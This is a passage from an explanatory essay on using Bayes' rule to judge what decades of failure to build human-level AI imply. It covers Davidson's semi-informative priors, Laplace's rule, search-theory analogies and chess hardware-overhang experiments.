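Sometimes researchers already have the idea they need but cannot tell that it is good, as with backpropagation before graphics chips made large networks practical. Finding out which ideas a decade lacked therefore also means looking through the ones its researchers published and gave up on.

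## Calculating how far a failed decade should move you

A shortage of compute, of ideas or of data would each explain ten years without human-level AI, but these shortages do not make ten such years equally probable. Bayes' rule turns the differences into a change of belief. Take the probability you gave each explanation before the decade, and multiply it by its likelihood, which is how probable the failure would be if that explanation were true. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. For an explanation H and a failure F,

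P(H given F) = P(H) × P(F given H) / P(F),

where P(F) is the sum of the products for all the explanations.

Search teams use the same calculation to find lost ships and aircraft. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they applied it to an airliner that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. They represented the possible positions of the wreck by 75,000 points of equal weight. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and then rescaled the weights. Points that the searchers had covered well lost most of their weight, and the rest gained. Two unsearched points that had been equally likely before a failed search stayed equally likely after it. French investigators used the resulting map to plan a new search in 2011, which found the wreck after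 a week.

Failure counts against an explanation if success was more probable under it than under its rivals, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly false. But the saying is nearly true when success was improbable anyway. If success had a 1% chance under an explanation, that explanation has a likelihood of 0.99 after a failure, so the failure hardly affects it.

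### One decade and three explanations

Suppose that computers reached an estimated compute threshold ten years ago and that nobody has built human-level AI since. Consider three explanations:

- A: the estimated compute was all that was missing.
- B: only compute is missing, but more of it than estimated.
- C: something other than compute is missing, such as an idea or the right data, whether or not more compute is needed too.

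The probabilities below are illustrative. Before the decade, A has a probability of 40%, B 20% and C 40%. If A is true, researchers have a 15% chance of success each year, so the likelihood of ten failures is 0.85^10 = 0.20. If B is true, they can't succeed with the compute they have, so failure is certain. If C is true, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody supplies the missing ingredient and succeeds, so the likelihood of ten failures is 0.98^10 = 0.82.

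| Explanation | Before | Likelihood of ten failures | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: estimated compute was enough | 40% | 0.20 | 0.079 | 13% |
| B: more compute needed | 20% | 1.00 | 0.200 | 33% |
| C: something else missing | 40% | 0.82 | 0.327 | 54% |

The failed decade has cut A to a third of its former probability. B has grown by a factor of 1.65 and C by only 1.35, because failure was certain under B but only probable under C. C gained about as many percentage points as B only because it started with twice as many. A and B together still have 46%, down from 60%. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the estimate of how much compute is enough than against the view that compute is what's missing.

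If the failures continue while compute stays the same, B becomes even more probable. It overtakes C after about 35 years and reaches a probability of 58% after 50. Someone might find the missing idea in any year, so a very long run of failures counts against C as well, but further failures with too little compute never count against B.

Grace avoided this problem by drawing the inference only if we were *sure* that we had passed human-level hardware. In the example, being sure means giving B no probability. If A and C then start at 50% each, they end at 19% and 81%. So most of the strength of the case against compute comes from confidence that we had passed human-level hardware, and that confidence needs a basis other than the failure.

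### When the test may have been unfair

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own, because deriving a prediction requires further assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. When the prediction fails, the experimenter learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this argument from physics to all knowledge. For A, the most important further assumption is that the decade was a fair test.

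Suppose there was only a 30% chance that the decade met the conditions for a fair test, and that failure was certain if it didn't. The likelihood of failure under A is then

0.3 × 0.197 + 0.7 = 0.76,

and the three explanations end at 37%, 24% and 39%, almost exactly where they began. This calculation leaves C's yearly chance at 2%, although an unfair decade would also make success harder if C were true. Treating A and C alike gives 34%, 23% and 43%, which is still a small change.

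The 70% chance of an unfair test also limits how much the failure can show. Even if A had guaranteed success in a fair decade, the likelihood of failure under A would have been 0.7, and A's probability would have ended at 35%. Finding out what researchers did with their computers is therefore more useful than arguing about whether A's yearly chance of success was 15% or 25%.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives a general formula for sharing blame between a hypothesis and the assumptions used to test it, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

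P(h after failure) = P(h) × (1 – a) / (1 – a × P(h)).

Here h is the main hypothesis, and a is the probability that the further assumptions hold if h is true. The formula applies when failure is impossible if h and the assumptions are all true, and certain otherwise. Let h be the view that only compute is missing, which covers A and B and starts at 60%. Given h, the estimate has a two-thirds chance of being right. Even if the decade was certainly a fair test of the estimate, a is two thirds and failure still leaves h at 33%. If the decade had a 30% chance of being a fair test, a is 0.2 and h falls only to 55%.

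Gershman argues that keeping a belief after a failed prediction can be reasonable rather than stubborn. If people had good reason for the belief and less reason for the other assumptions behind the prediction, they should mostly blame those assumptions.

The search for the Air France wreck shows how people can be misled if they don't consider that a test may have been unfair. For 31 days, ships listened for the beacons attached to the flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh noted that the ships seem to have passed over the crash site, but the beacons had failed. Anyone who ruled out that area because of the silence would never have found the wreck.

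Stone and colleagues gave the investigators two maps, one that assumed the beacons had worked and another that assumed they had failed. Hearing no signal from the beacons was evidence about both where the wreck was and whether the beacons had worked. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone agreed that it would have been better to calculate the two together.

A failed decade is also evidence about whether it was a fair test. In the example, the chance that it was fair falls from 30% to 22%. For someone certain of A, it falls to 8%, so that person will say the test must have been unfair and, given the starting numbers, will be right to say so.

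But anyone who uses this defence has to accept that success was unlikely from the start. With a 30% chance of a fair test, the decade had only a 24% chance of success under A. An enthusiast who promised investors an 80% chance at the start can't defend A at the end by saying that the decade probably wasn't a fair test.

A defender of A and a critic can each choose a chance of fairness that gives the answer they want, and Bayes' rule can't determine which number is right. But the calculation lets them see that they disagree about fairness and not about, say, how clever researchers were, and people can look for evidence about fairness.

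### A second decade with more compute

Now suppose a second decade also fails, this one certainly a fair test, and compute grows a thousandfold during it. The likelihoods for A and C are the same as before. The likelihood for B changes because some of the larger amounts of compute that might have been enough are now within reach. Suppose that, if B is true, there was a 50% chance of no success during the decade. That figure stands in for a full calculation that spreads belief over many possible amounts of compute. Starting from 13%, 33% and 54%, the probabilities become 4% for A, 26% for B and 70% for C.

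If compute had stayed the same, failure under B would again have been certain, and the result would have been 3%, 41% and 55%. Failure to reach human-level AI in the second decade therefore moves belief from B to C only if compute grows. In general, failure favours C over B only if success was more probable under B than under C. With growing compute, the chance of success was 50% under B and 18% under C.

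Two cases from astronomy, which Gershman also discusses, show why B is worth considering, but not indefinitely. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it.

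Before astronomers checked with telescopes, the two proposals looked equally reasonable, because each preserved Newton's theory and predicted what they should find. The proposal that AI needs more compute than estimated is likewise acceptable only if it implies that success will probably come once researchers have the larger amount. Raising the threshold a thousandfold whenever computers reach it gives B a likelihood of 1 in every decade, so no failure can count against B.

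The second decade would be weaker evidence if the extra compute also helped researchers find the missing idea. Suppose it raised C's yearly chance of success from 2% to 7%. Ten years of failure would then have a likelihood of 0.48 under C, about the same as B's 0.5, and the probabilities would end at 6%, 37% and 58%. The ratio of B to C would barely change. Anyone who believes, as Moravec did in the 1970s, that large machines are a good way to discover algorithms should therefore learn less about the obstacle from this failure than someone who expects ideas to come from thought alone.

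### Which numbers matter most

The table shows how changing one part of the example affects the result after the first decade. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| 30% chance of a fair test | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Chance of success under A is 8% a year | 25% | 29% | 47% |
| Chance under A is uncertain, starting at 15% | 22% | 30% | 49% |
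| Chance of success under C is 5% a year | 15% | 39% | 46% |
| Start at 18%, 42% and 40% | 5% | 54% | 42% |
| Start at 50%, 0% and 50% | 19% | 0% | 81% |

How far A falls depends mainly on how much you doubt that the test was fair, and how A's lost probability is split between B and C depends mainly on B's starting probability. The row that starts at 18%, 42% and 40% uses AI Impacts' 2017 estimate of a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed. It gives the view that only compute is missing the same 60% as before, but assigns just 30% of that to A. This view still has 58% after the decade, so for someone that unsure of the threshold, ten years of failure are almost no evidence about whether compute is the obstacle.

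A yearly chance of 15% under A is also higher than the optimists' own forecasts suggest, since it implies a 96% chance of success within twenty years. Shulman and Sandberg set out an argument that cheap hardware would "probably" lead to the software within two decades. If "probably" means about 80%, the yearly chance is 8%, and the likelihood of ten failures is 0.43 instead of 0.20. If the chance under A were only 2% a year, the same as under C, no number of failures could shift belief between them.

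Nobody knows the yearly chance exactly, and this uncertainty weakens the evidence further. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and each failure as a reason to lower one's estimate of that chance. In the version he mostly uses, an initial chance of 1 in X becomes 1 in (X + n) after n failures. Multiplying the chances of failure in each of ten years gives

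P(ten failures) = (X – 1) / (X + 9).

With an initial chance of 15%, X is about 6.7 and the likelihood is 0.36. This is higher than 0.20 because success may have been harder than expected all along, and each failure makes that more probable. If A is true, the estimated chance of success in the next year falls from 15% to 6% by the end of the decade.

Davidson also considers models in which success requires several separate achievements. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low and overtakes the simple model's only after 25 to 50 years. If building an AI is like that even with enough compute, failure in the first decade after the threshold matters least.

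If you start with a high estimate of the chance of success, repeated failure can shift your view too far. Davidson gave a 20% starting probability to human-level AI being impossible, then counted every year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure. The probability of impossibility rose to only 21% with an initial yearly chance of success of 1 in 1,000, but to 67% with 1 in 10. Davidson found the second update implausibly large and took it as a strong reason to prefer an initial chance below 1 in 20.

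This is reasonable if one's scepticism about impossibility rests on other grounds. But someone who lowers the initial chance *because* AI has not arrived, and then also updates on the failure, counts the same evidence twice. Davidson warns that the starting weights must not take the failure into account. In the A, B and C example, 40%, 20% and 40% have to be what one would have said before the decade began.

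### Ten attempts that are really one

The example multiplies the chances of failure in ten years. People often do the same with ten research groups, but chances can be multiplied only if each attempt adds independent evidence. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, illustrates this with two boxes of balls. Drawing a white ball makes one box thirteen times more credible than the other. If you put the ball back, shake the box and draw white again, the factor rises to 13 × 13 = 169, but it stays at 13 if you just look at the same ball again.

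Suppose ten groups each have a 15% chance of success over the decade if A is true. If their results are independent, the likelihood that all ten fail is 0.20. But if they all use the same method, which has a 15% chance of working, and all succeed if it works, the likelihood is 0.85, and nine of the ten failures add no evidence.

Most real cases fall somewhere between. Say the shared method has a 50% chance of being suitable, and each group has a 30% chance with a suitable method, so that each still has a 15% chance overall. The likelihood that all ten fail is

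0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7^10 = 0.51.

A then ends at 28% instead of 13%. Adding more groups hardly lowers it further, because the likelihood can't fall below the 50% chance that the method was unsuitable. So the failure of ten expert-system projects in the 1980s was much weaker evidence about what the decade's computers could do than the failure of five expert-system and five neural-network projects would have been.

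Ten years of failure by a group that keeps using the same method are not ten independent trials either. But if you have already allowed for this by lowering the probability that the decade was a fair test, discounting the failures again for sharing a method would count the same problem twice.

### Failure with partial success

Davidson's model deliberately uses only whether anyone has built human-level AI and how much time, labour and compute researchers had spent trying. For the same spending of these inputs, it gives the same result for a decade in which programs learned nothing as for one in which they learned most of what people can do. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists among the model's weaknesses that it ignores how close AI already is to the goal, which could be very informative.

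Partial results can outweigh the failure itself. Suppose that throughout the first decade, a fixed method kept improving with every increase in compute. In a decade without human-level AI, let this pattern have a probability of 0.6 if only compute is missing and 0.2 if something else is. The probabilities then move from 13%, 33% and 54% to 20%, 52% and 28%. If the method had stopped improving instead, which has a probability of 0.4 if only compute is missing and 0.8 if something else is, they would have moved to 8%, 21% and 70%. This one measured trend changes the probabilities as much as the second decade of failure does.

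### A's defeat and C's victory

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg took the modest results of a billionfold growth in hardware as a sign that AI had a "serial bottleneck". On this view, progress depends on rare algorithmic inventions that come one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten. The view may be right, but during most of that growth computers were too slow even by the low estimates of the brain's computing power. Failure during that period was certain under B, so it could not favour C over B.

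C also combines several explanations, so its probability has to be divided among them. Suppose its initial 40% consisted of 25% for missing ideas, 10% for missing data and 5% for human-level AI being impossible on digital computers. Suppose also that the yearly chance of success is still 2% if ideas or data are missing, and zero if human-level AI is impossible. After the first failed decade, the probability is 33% for missing ideas, 13% for missing data and 8% for impossibility. B is also at 33%, so someone who initially thought missing ideas were a more likely obstacle than a higher compute threshold should now think the two are about equally likely.

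## Counting failures when the compute needed is unknown

Estimates of the compute that human-level AI needs span many factors of ten, so a failed attempt rules out some amounts and leaves others open. An empty drawer does the same for someone searching a desk for a letter. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine an assistant who puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and otherwise leaves them somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely. The problem is to find, after several empty drawers, how likely the letter is to be in the desk at all and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

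The same reasoning applies to amounts of compute in place of drawers. Suppose someone divides the range from 10^21 to 10^29 FLOP of training into eight tenfold steps. They assign each step a 10% chance of containing the amount needed, and a 20% chance that no step works with present methods. Developers then try the first five steps, up to 10^26 FLOP, and fail.

The easiest way to update, which one of the students discovered, is to imagine ten equally likely places: the eight steps and two places outside the range. Five are now empty and five remain. The next step is one of those five, so it has a 20% chance. The three remaining steps have 60% between them, and "none" has doubled from 20% to 40%. In general, with n steps, an initial chance L that one of them works, and i steps already found empty,

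chance for the next step = L / (n – iL),

chance for all the remaining steps = L(n – i) / (n – iL).

| Empty steps | Next step | All remaining steps | None of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | – | 0% | 100% |

Each failure raises the chance that the next step will succeed, because fewer places are left. The chance that any of the remaining steps will succeed still falls, because each failure eliminates a step while the two places outside the range remain possible.

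People find this hard. Of 61 students, 12 saw that one chance rises while the other falls, and none got the numbers right. Many held one of the starting figures fixed. Someone who keeps the desk's chance at 80% will still give the last three drawers a combined 80% after five failures, while someone who keeps each drawer at 10% will give them only 30%. The correct figure is 60%. An enthusiast for compute could easily make the first mistake, and a sceptic the second.

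### Why both sides can cite the same failure

After five empty steps, the chance of success with the next tenfold increase has doubled, and so has the chance of "none", so the enthusiast and the sceptic can each correctly point to a doubling. "None" is still twice as likely as the sixth step, as it was at the start, because the empty steps give no reason to favour one remaining possibility over another.

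They may still disagree about whether to go on. If every step cost the same, anyone who thought the first worth trying should try all eight, since the chance of success keeps rising. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, prove a similar result for a model where at most one of many research projects can succeed. If a search is worth starting, the best plan is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. But later steps in compute cost far more than earlier ones. At 2020 prices, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, a run at the top of the first step cost $100,000 and one at the top of the sixth would have cost $10 billion. The price rises 100,000-fold between those steps, while the chance of success only doubles.

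The example also assumes that the steps start out equally likely. Suppose the eight steps instead had chances of 24%, 18%, 13%, 9%, 7%, 4%, 3% and 2%. After five failures, the sixth step would have a 14% chance, up from 4% but still below the first step's original 24%, and "none" would have a 69% chance. So an enthusiast who originally expected AI to need little compute should lose more hope than one who had no idea how much it would need.

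Two further complications make the failures weaker evidence. Developers can fail even with enough compute, just as a searcher can overlook a letter that is in the drawer. If each step had only a 30% chance of being a fair test, there would still be a 41% chance that the compute needed was at one of the five steps already tried, compared with 12% for the sixth step and 24% for "none". Methods also improve, so an amount of compute that was too small in 2020 may be enough later, and developers then have to try it again.

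### Laplace's rule

The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only if the searcher remembers which drawers were empty. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets and picks drawers at random. After five failed tries, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to 8%. Repeated attempts with the same compute are more like the professor's search than one that keeps track of the empty drawers.

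In notes added to an online copy of Falk and colleagues' chapter, the writer Gwern connects it with AI forecasting by quoting a 2012 model by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. In the model, the toss of a weighted coin decides each year whether AI arrives, and nobody knows the weighting. Fifty-six years without AI would have a probability of 0.3% if the yearly chance of AI were 10%, but 57% if it were 1%. Those years of failure are strong evidence that AI is not easy, but they hardly help distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

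The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had already solved the general problem, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, beforehand, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next one is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Davidson first applied this rule to AI by counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field is usually said to have begun, as a failed trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64, which gives a 1 in 66 chance for 2021. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is

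65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%,

so the chance of human-level AI by 2036 comes out at 20%.

The rule would have been too optimistic in 1956. It would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have accepted any of these numbers, and a forecast that starts so high is still too high after 64 failures.

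### A rule with four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but made its hidden assumptions adjustable. The forecaster chooses:

- f, the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
- v, the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate;
- a start date, before which failures do not count;
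- a definition of a trial, such as one year of research.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (n + v/f).

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. The smaller v is, the more a run of failures lowers the chance of success. If f is 1/100, then after fifty failed years the chance for the next year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, 1 in 150 if v is 1, and 1 in 105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the drop was too large with a v of 0.1 and too small with a v of 10, and mostly used 1.

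The choice of f matters far more, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson looked at several kinds of comparable achievement. Eleven ambitious successes in science and engineering took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out failures, so he used it to support values from 1/3000 to 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transform society suggested an f below about 1/130. Mathematicians resolve notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, which suggested a similar figure. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Reviewers proposed other comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, and anyone who found those apt would choose a much lower f. Epoch AI regards the choice of comparisons as one of the most important parts of the method.

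When v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials simplifies to

m / (1/f – 1 + n + m).

The table applies this to the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036. The middle column shows what the chance would have been with no failures to count.

| First-trial probability | No failures counted | Failures since 2000 | Failures since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 43% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 19% | 12% |
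| 1/100 | 14% | 12% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

For someone who starts at 1/300, sixty-four years of failure lower the chance by about one percentage point. Failure makes a large difference only to people who expected early success, and failure alone cannot make the chance very low. Even for a forecaster who was extremely optimistic in 1956, the formula with v at 1 still gives about 20% after 64 failures. To get 1%, a forecaster must have believed before anyone tried that AI would probably take centuries.

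Davidson chose 2000 as the late start because a billion dollars could by then buy a computer that matched Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's speed. With a budget of $1 million, the start would be about 2016, leaving only four failed years before 2021, and an f of 1/100 would give a 13% chance. One can also argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally would then give a chance of about 0.2%. But if each year is weighted in proportion to its technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and an f of 1/100 gives a 5% chance.

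### Counting compute instead of years

A year in which researchers get ten times more compute is a better test than a year in which their compute stays the same. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This definition suits someone who does not know even roughly how much compute is needed, because it counts an increase from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP the same as an increase from 10^28 to 10^29. Each tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. A year contains about 40 trials if the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 21 months, as it did before 2010, and about 129 if it grows 3.6-fold a year.

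The formula for m trials works equally well in tenfold steps if 1/f – 1 becomes the number of steps needed for an even chance of success. In one version, Davidson started counting at 10^21 FLOP, the two-week figure, and gave an even chance of success by 10^41 FLOP, the evolution figure. That is twenty steps. GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 of them by 2020. He expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036 and spending on the largest run to reach somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion, which adds 3.3 to 6.3 steps. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore between

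3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13% and 6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 22%.

If we counted no failures, the figures would be 14% and 24%, so the failures up to 2020 lower them by only a percentage point or two. If we kept the twenty steps but started counting from a dollar's worth of compute in 1956, there would have been almost eighteen failed steps by 2020, and the chance would fall to between 8% and 14%. The late start avoids this fall because it leaves out attempts that had far too little compute to succeed. This quantifies Bostrom's argument that failures on weak machines show nothing about the future.

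Davidson also ran the calculation as a drawer search. He spread 80% evenly over the same twenty steps, 4% each, and kept 20% for amounts beyond the evolution figure. The steps that had failed by 2020 raised the chance for each remaining step to about 4.5%, giving a 15% to 28% chance by 2036. This is higher than the trial model's result, even though both start at the same place, because each failure in the drawer search raises the next step's chance of success instead of lowering it.

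The drawer search is better for anyone confident of an upper limit. Suppose you know that AI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and are 90% sure that 10^40 is enough. To leave only 10% of the probability above 10^40, the trial model has to put more than half below 10^23. If you become 95% sure that 10^40 is enough, the model has to put more than half below about 10^21. Greater confidence in a very high upper limit should not make success with the lowest amounts of compute so much more likely. Davidson acknowledges the problem and recommends spreading belief evenly over the steps in such cases.

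Defining a trial in a third way, as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, gave a central estimate of 8% by 2036. The estimate was 4% when trials were defined by calendar years and 15% when they were defined by compute. The researcher and compute estimates were higher because both inputs were growing unusually fast, so the same sixteen years contained more trials.

### Weighting whole models

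None of these models is clearly right, so Davidson used Bayes' rule to give less weight to those under which success by 2020 had been likely, then averaged them all.

He shows why this adjustment is necessary with the example of a button that either never makes a sound or makes one on half of all presses. Both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone who never revises the 50–50 split will give every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But the same person believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%.

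If three versions of the calendar-year model, with f at 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, each start with a third of the weight, their weights after 64 failures are 7%, 36% and 56%. The average chance by 2036 is then 5.4%, instead of the 9.5% that fixed weights would give. Failures count much less against models with a late start. When Davidson paired the central calendar-year model with an optimistic compute model that began in 1956, the compute model's weight fell from 50% to 23%. When he paired it with the one that began at 10^21 FLOP, the compute model's weight rose to 55%, because success by 2020 was unlikely under that model.

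The final estimates also include a model in which human-level AI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Human-level AI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Human-level AI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

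In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, Davidson concludes that failure up to 2020 tends to keep the chance of AI by 2036 below 15% but cannot justify a chance below 5%. The low estimate of 1% comes mainly from an f of 1/1000. Davidson's conclusion is sound within the formula, and it answers people who say that AI must be far off *because* it has taken so long. People who think so for other reasons can accept it without changing their minds.

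### Objections and replies

AI research differs from a series of coin tosses. It had no clear first trial, and wherever one starts counting, it could not have succeeded in 1957 because nobody had yet done the work that later researchers built on. Davidson addresses this objection when replying to two of the report's reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

His main answer is that the trials are only a device for producing a probability distribution over the total time, labour or compute that AI will take. If that distribution starts at a reasonable height, falls at a reasonable rate and leaves a reasonable amount of probability for the distant future, it doesn't matter that the story about trials is false. The size of a trial doesn't matter either, provided one sets f from the chance of success over a fixed period. For example, if that chance is 10% for the first twenty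 years, switching from yearly to monthly trials makes each trial less likely to succeed but barely changes the forecast.

To check how much the distribution's shape matters, Davidson used his models in which AI requires several independent achievements. He held the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, the figure that an f of 1/300 gives. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises with the number of achievements because these models move probability from the early years to later ones. He expected other reasonable distributions to change the result by less than a factor of two, but admitted that the argument was not conclusive.

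These models assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing in 2020. If the number is known, the probability can be much lower. Under Laplace's rule, one missing achievement has a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, but three independent ones have only a 0.2^3, or 0.8%, chance of all being achieved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) similarly multiply the probabilities of many necessary steps to reach the very low figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The weak point of such calculations is the assumption of independence. In Davidson's version, even if researchers had already completed 997 of a thousand achievements, their success would give no reason to expect the last three to be easier.

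Visible progress before success is a more serious difficulty, and the reply about distributions does not remove it. We can be sure that nobody will found a large colony on Mars next year because we would already see the preparations. Davidson suggests using the method in such cases to forecast when the first signs will appear. For AI, he left it to forecasters to add such evidence afterwards, though that evidence can outweigh the failure itself.

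### How the forecasts have fared

An 8% forecast for 2036 cannot be scored in 2026, and neither outcome would refute it, but its assumptions about compute can already be compared with events. If the largest training runs of 2026 use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, as the recent trend implies, they are 3.1 tenfold steps beyond GPT-3. Davidson's lower projection allowed 3.3 steps for the whole period to 2036, and even his higher one assumed a slower average pace than this, so the trials came much faster than he expected.

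He had also calculated that if AI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Much of that drop comes from having five fewer years left, rather than from counting five more failures. In the calendar-year model with an f of 1/300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and it would have fallen almost as far if those five years had not counted as failures.

Some forecasters who used other evidence gave much higher probabilities. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a January 2023 forecast by the forecasting group Samotsvety that gave an 81% chance by 2100, four times Davidson's central figure. The 2021 numbers are therefore best read as what failure up to 2020 could justify on its own. We don't know whether the method gives good forecasts in general. Davidson wanted to test it on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform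 the century, but left that for future work.

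## Testing the method on cases where the obstacle is known

We can run a smaller check than the one Davidson had in mind by looking at past cases where somebody later changed one ingredient and kept the rest fixed, or nearly so. For each case, we can ask what a forecaster would have concluded from the failures at the time, and whether that conclusion was right.

### Chess programs on old and new machines

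Deep Blue, which had the chess power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could have done the same with modern software. He had Stockfish 8, which searches through possible moves and doesn't use a neural network, play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a few older programs. He measured the results in Elo points, the standard chess rating. (A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%.) He then used benchmarks of old machines to find the year in which a computer could have examined the same number of positions.

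Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, when it was slowed to 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. A year after this experiment, Hippke repeated it in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors instead of converting from MIPS. This moved the date for Kasparov's level to 1997, though Hippke warned that the match between speed and year could still be off by a factor of a few. The chess programs people actually had did not reach that level on a desktop computer until about 2006.

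So for about nine years the desktop computer was fast enough but the program was missing. A forecaster who claimed in 1997 that desktops were fast enough, and then watched program after program fall short, would have correctly concluded from the three-line argument that something other than compute was missing. But nobody in 1997 had good grounds for claiming that desktops were fast enough. The only machine that had beaten Kasparov was thousands of times more powerful, so most people would sensibly have concluded that desktops were too slow. They would have been partly right, because faster desktops contributed to the success by 2006.

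Hippke also tried the reverse experiment, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't measure how much worse it was. Hippke therefore compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, so better software was worth five doublings of compute. Good desktop processors became only eight times faster over the same period, which is three doublings. Giving the old version the faster processor closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on which rating list is used to measure the gap. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split between software and hardware might differ in longer ones.

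Over a longer period, however, hardware progress has mattered more than algorithmic progress, judged by what it took to win the 1995 world computer chess championship. A commenter on Hippke's graphs looked at Fritz, the program that won. Modern algorithms could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used, while the old algorithms on modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what Fritz's compute cost.

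The same commenter pointed out that the answer reverses if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015. Software then matters far more, because in practice nobody can give a 1995 program enough compute to catch up. Hippke's measurements suggest that this is because extra compute helps a program much less once it has plenty. Halving Stockfish 8's compute lowered its rating by 14 points when it was examining 17 million positions per move, and by 335 points when it was examining 8,500. If old programs level off in the same way at a lower rating, more hardware will not lift them to the modern level. Hippke also found that modern software has a smaller advantage on computers from the 1980s, much as the Transformer has a smaller advantage in small training runs.

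The claim that the 1990s lacked only the program also leaves out the compute needed to develop it. Stockfish's developers check their changes by playing thousands of fast games. A good desktop processor of 2021 examines about 71 million positions a second, compared with 6,200 for a Pentium from 1995, so a test that takes one minute today would have taken the Pentium eight days. Programmers in 1995 had enough compute to run something like Stockfish 8, but nowhere near as much as its developers used to find and tune it. The commenter chose Stockfish 8 over programs with neural networks to exclude development compute, but this excludes only the compute used to train a network, not the compute used for test games.

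### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created the network in 2022 to find out how much 33 years of new methods would improve it. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of course materials, turns the experiment into an exercise for students.

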